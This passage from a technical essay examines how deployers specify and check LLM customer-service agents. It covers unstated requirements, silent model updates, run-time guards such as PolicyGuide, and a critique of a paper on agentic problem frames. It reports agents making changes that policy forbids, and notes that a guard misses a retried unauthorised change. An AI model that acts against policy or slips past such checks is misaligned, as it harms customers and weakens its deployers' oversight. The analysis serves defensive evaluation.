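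In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs, but on average, leaving a requirement out lowered the success rate by 22.6%. The models did well on unstated requirements about format (70.7% of cases) and poorly on ones that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. A company's policy contains many conditional rules.

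Success also varied across prompts more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An engineer who rewords one instruction can therefore change how the model handles something the prompt doesn't mention.

Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements in the prompt, gpt-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average. If the failures were independent, fewer than 5% of its outputs would meet all 19.

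The study covers 60 requirements and models from 2024 and early 2025, and none of its tasks involves changing a customer's data. Newer models probably cope better with long prompts, but somebody still has to find out what the requirements are. In the test by Shi and colleagues, an AI system has to build a customer-service agent from a company's records, and some requirements are available only from a simulated client. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. One reason was that the systems asked the client almost nothing.

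### When the supplier replaces the model

The model is part of S, so when a supplier replaces it, the deployer has a new specification S′ even if the prompt, tools and policy are unchanged. The deployer has to renew its evidence, as it does after retraining, but here it didn't choose the change and may not know about it. Yang and colleagues note that suppliers sometimes update models silently.

They measured the effect of model updates with three successive versions of gpt-4o and three of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but in 22.9% of cases the success rate on a requirement fell. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of gpt-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

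Suppliers often let customers request a dated version of a model, which delays the problem until the supplier retires that version. The deployer then has to test again. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of all known requirements, including those that the prompt omits, and checking every new model against it.

Comparing two models takes more runs than a company might expect. Suppose the old model succeeds on 90% of requests and the new one on 85%. If the company runs 50 equally hard tasks once with each model, the new model will score at least as well as the old one about a quarter of the time. The company would then accept a model that fails 50% more customers. The language models that play the customer or judge the output also have to stay the same during the comparison, because changing them could change the score.

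### Repairs from outside the model

Like a carmaker that buys a finished detector, a deployer without access to the weights or the training data must rely mainly on changing the system architecture, which here means the prompt, the tools and the checks. It can also switch to another model, but that replaces the old model's good behavior as well as its mistakes.

The easiest first step is to improve the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried two programs that search for better prompts and score each candidate against the full list of requirements. The programs raised the success rate by 4.8% on average. One also chooses which requirements to state, and it shortened prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements that the model already met. The company then relies on the model to meet those requirements without instructions. That behavior is more likely to change with the next update than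 behavior the prompt specifies, so the company should repeat the search whenever the model changes.

Run-time guards check an agent's actions before they take effect. Kang and colleagues compared three kinds of check around GPT 5.4. ToolGuard consists of fixed code that checks each proposed change. PolicyGuard has a second language model read the conversation and approve or block the change. PolicyGuide, their own method, uses a diagram of all the steps in the policy. Before every reply, a second language model works out which step the conversation has reached and tells the agent what to do next. These are the results for single attempts at the airline tasks:

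| Check | Tasks with a forbidden change | Tasks with a permitted change | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

ToolGuard prevented most of the forbidden changes but halved the success rate on permitted ones. A guard that blocked every change would prevent all the forbidden ones but be useless to customers, so a deployer has to measure both how often forbidden changes are prevented and how often permitted ones succeed.

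PolicyGuide helped most in the telecom tasks, where about half of the policy's requirements prescribe an order of steps. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. In the shop tasks, where few rules concern the order of steps, it rose only from 59.6% to 61.4%. The average over all three domains rose from 42% to 62%.

The second model seems to be essential. When Kang and colleagues put the diagram into the agent's own prompt instead, consistent success on a set of 40 shop tasks fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models follow each instruction less reliably as the prompt gets longer.

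PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee compliance, because it removes only the first unauthorised change after each message from the customer. If the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. A tool that always refused forbidden changes would be safer, if programmers could express the rule in code. That is easy for "no changes to basic economy flights" and much harder for "the customer has clearly agreed". The second model also came from the same family as the agent in these experiments. With this arrangement, one update may change both the agent and its check.

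### Agentic Problem Frames

Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, argues that engineers can't settle the specification of an agent in advance, because requests are too vague. In Park's example, an employee writes "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week". What the agent should do depends on the company's travel rules, the employee's calendar and past preferences, and the hotels available that week. Park therefore replaces the single argument from D and S to R with a loop:

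1. Act: the model combines the request with this background to form a specification for the moment, Sₜ, and carries it out, for instance by making provisional bookings.
2. Verify: the system checks what actually happened. It looks for the electronic tickets in the employee's mailbox and asks the employee to approve the itinerary.
3. Refine: the system adds the confirmed results to its knowledge K, which becomes part of the background for the next round.

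An "agentic job description" sets out the agent's goal, its surroundings, its authority, the information it needs and how to judge its work. The checklist is useful, as is the distinction between a tool reporting success and a ticket actually arriving. But writing down limits on a model's authority doesn't ensure that the model respects them. Yao and colleagues traced a quarter of gpt-4o's failures in the shop to the agent misunderstanding or overlooking the shop's rules. In one case, it exchanged a single item straight away, although the policy required it to collect all the items first because an order can be exchanged only once.

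Park's main claim is that the loop converges on the requirement:

lim (t→T) {Sₜ, Kₜ₊₁} ⊢ R

Park writes that this formula "proves" that reliability emerges from repeated verification, even if nobody can inspect the model. However, the formula only states this claim, and Park gives no proof. A limit needs some measure of how far the system is from R, and Park doesn't define one. Park also makes no assumption about how often the model acts correctly or how often the verification is wrong.

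These assumptions affect the chance of success. Suppose each round produces a correct itinerary 60% of the time, and the system discards a wrong one and tries again. If verification never errs and wrong bookings cost nothing, the chance of success after five rounds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and it approaches 100% with more rounds. If verification instead accepts one wrong itinerary in ten, each round ends in a correct result with probability 60%, an accepted mistake with probability 4%, and another attempt with probability 36%. The chance of success then never exceeds 60 ÷ 64, or 94%, however many rounds the system uses. The accepted mistakes also enter K, where they can mislead the agent on later trips.

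Human approval is also an imperfect check. In one τ-bench run, the agent recommended a lamp, and the simulated customer approved it without checking whether it was the right one.

The loop also suits some requirements better than others. An agent that must book a trip by Friday can fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. Convergence helps here because one success in k attempts is enough, as in pass@k. But if the agent must never cancel a flight without the customer's consent, a single breach violates the requirement for good, and each further round is another opportunity for a breach. Every attempt must then be free of breaches, as in pass^k.

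Park's other example has a requirement of the second kind. An agent supervises industrial equipment and must maintain "an absolute safe state at all times". It can stop a motor when the vibration becomes dangerous, and a manager reviews the decision afterwards. If the agent stops the motor too late, what it learns may protect the next motor, but it has already violated the requirement.

Park designed both example systems on paper, without running or measuring them. The most similar system that has been measured is PolicyGuide, which also checks progress repeatedly and feeds the result back to the agent. It improved consistency considerably, but at least one of four attempts still failed on 38% of tasks. Park calls for partners to test the method in practice. They could give the travel assistant the same requests with one, two and five rounds of the loop, and count both broken travel rules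 and completed bookings.
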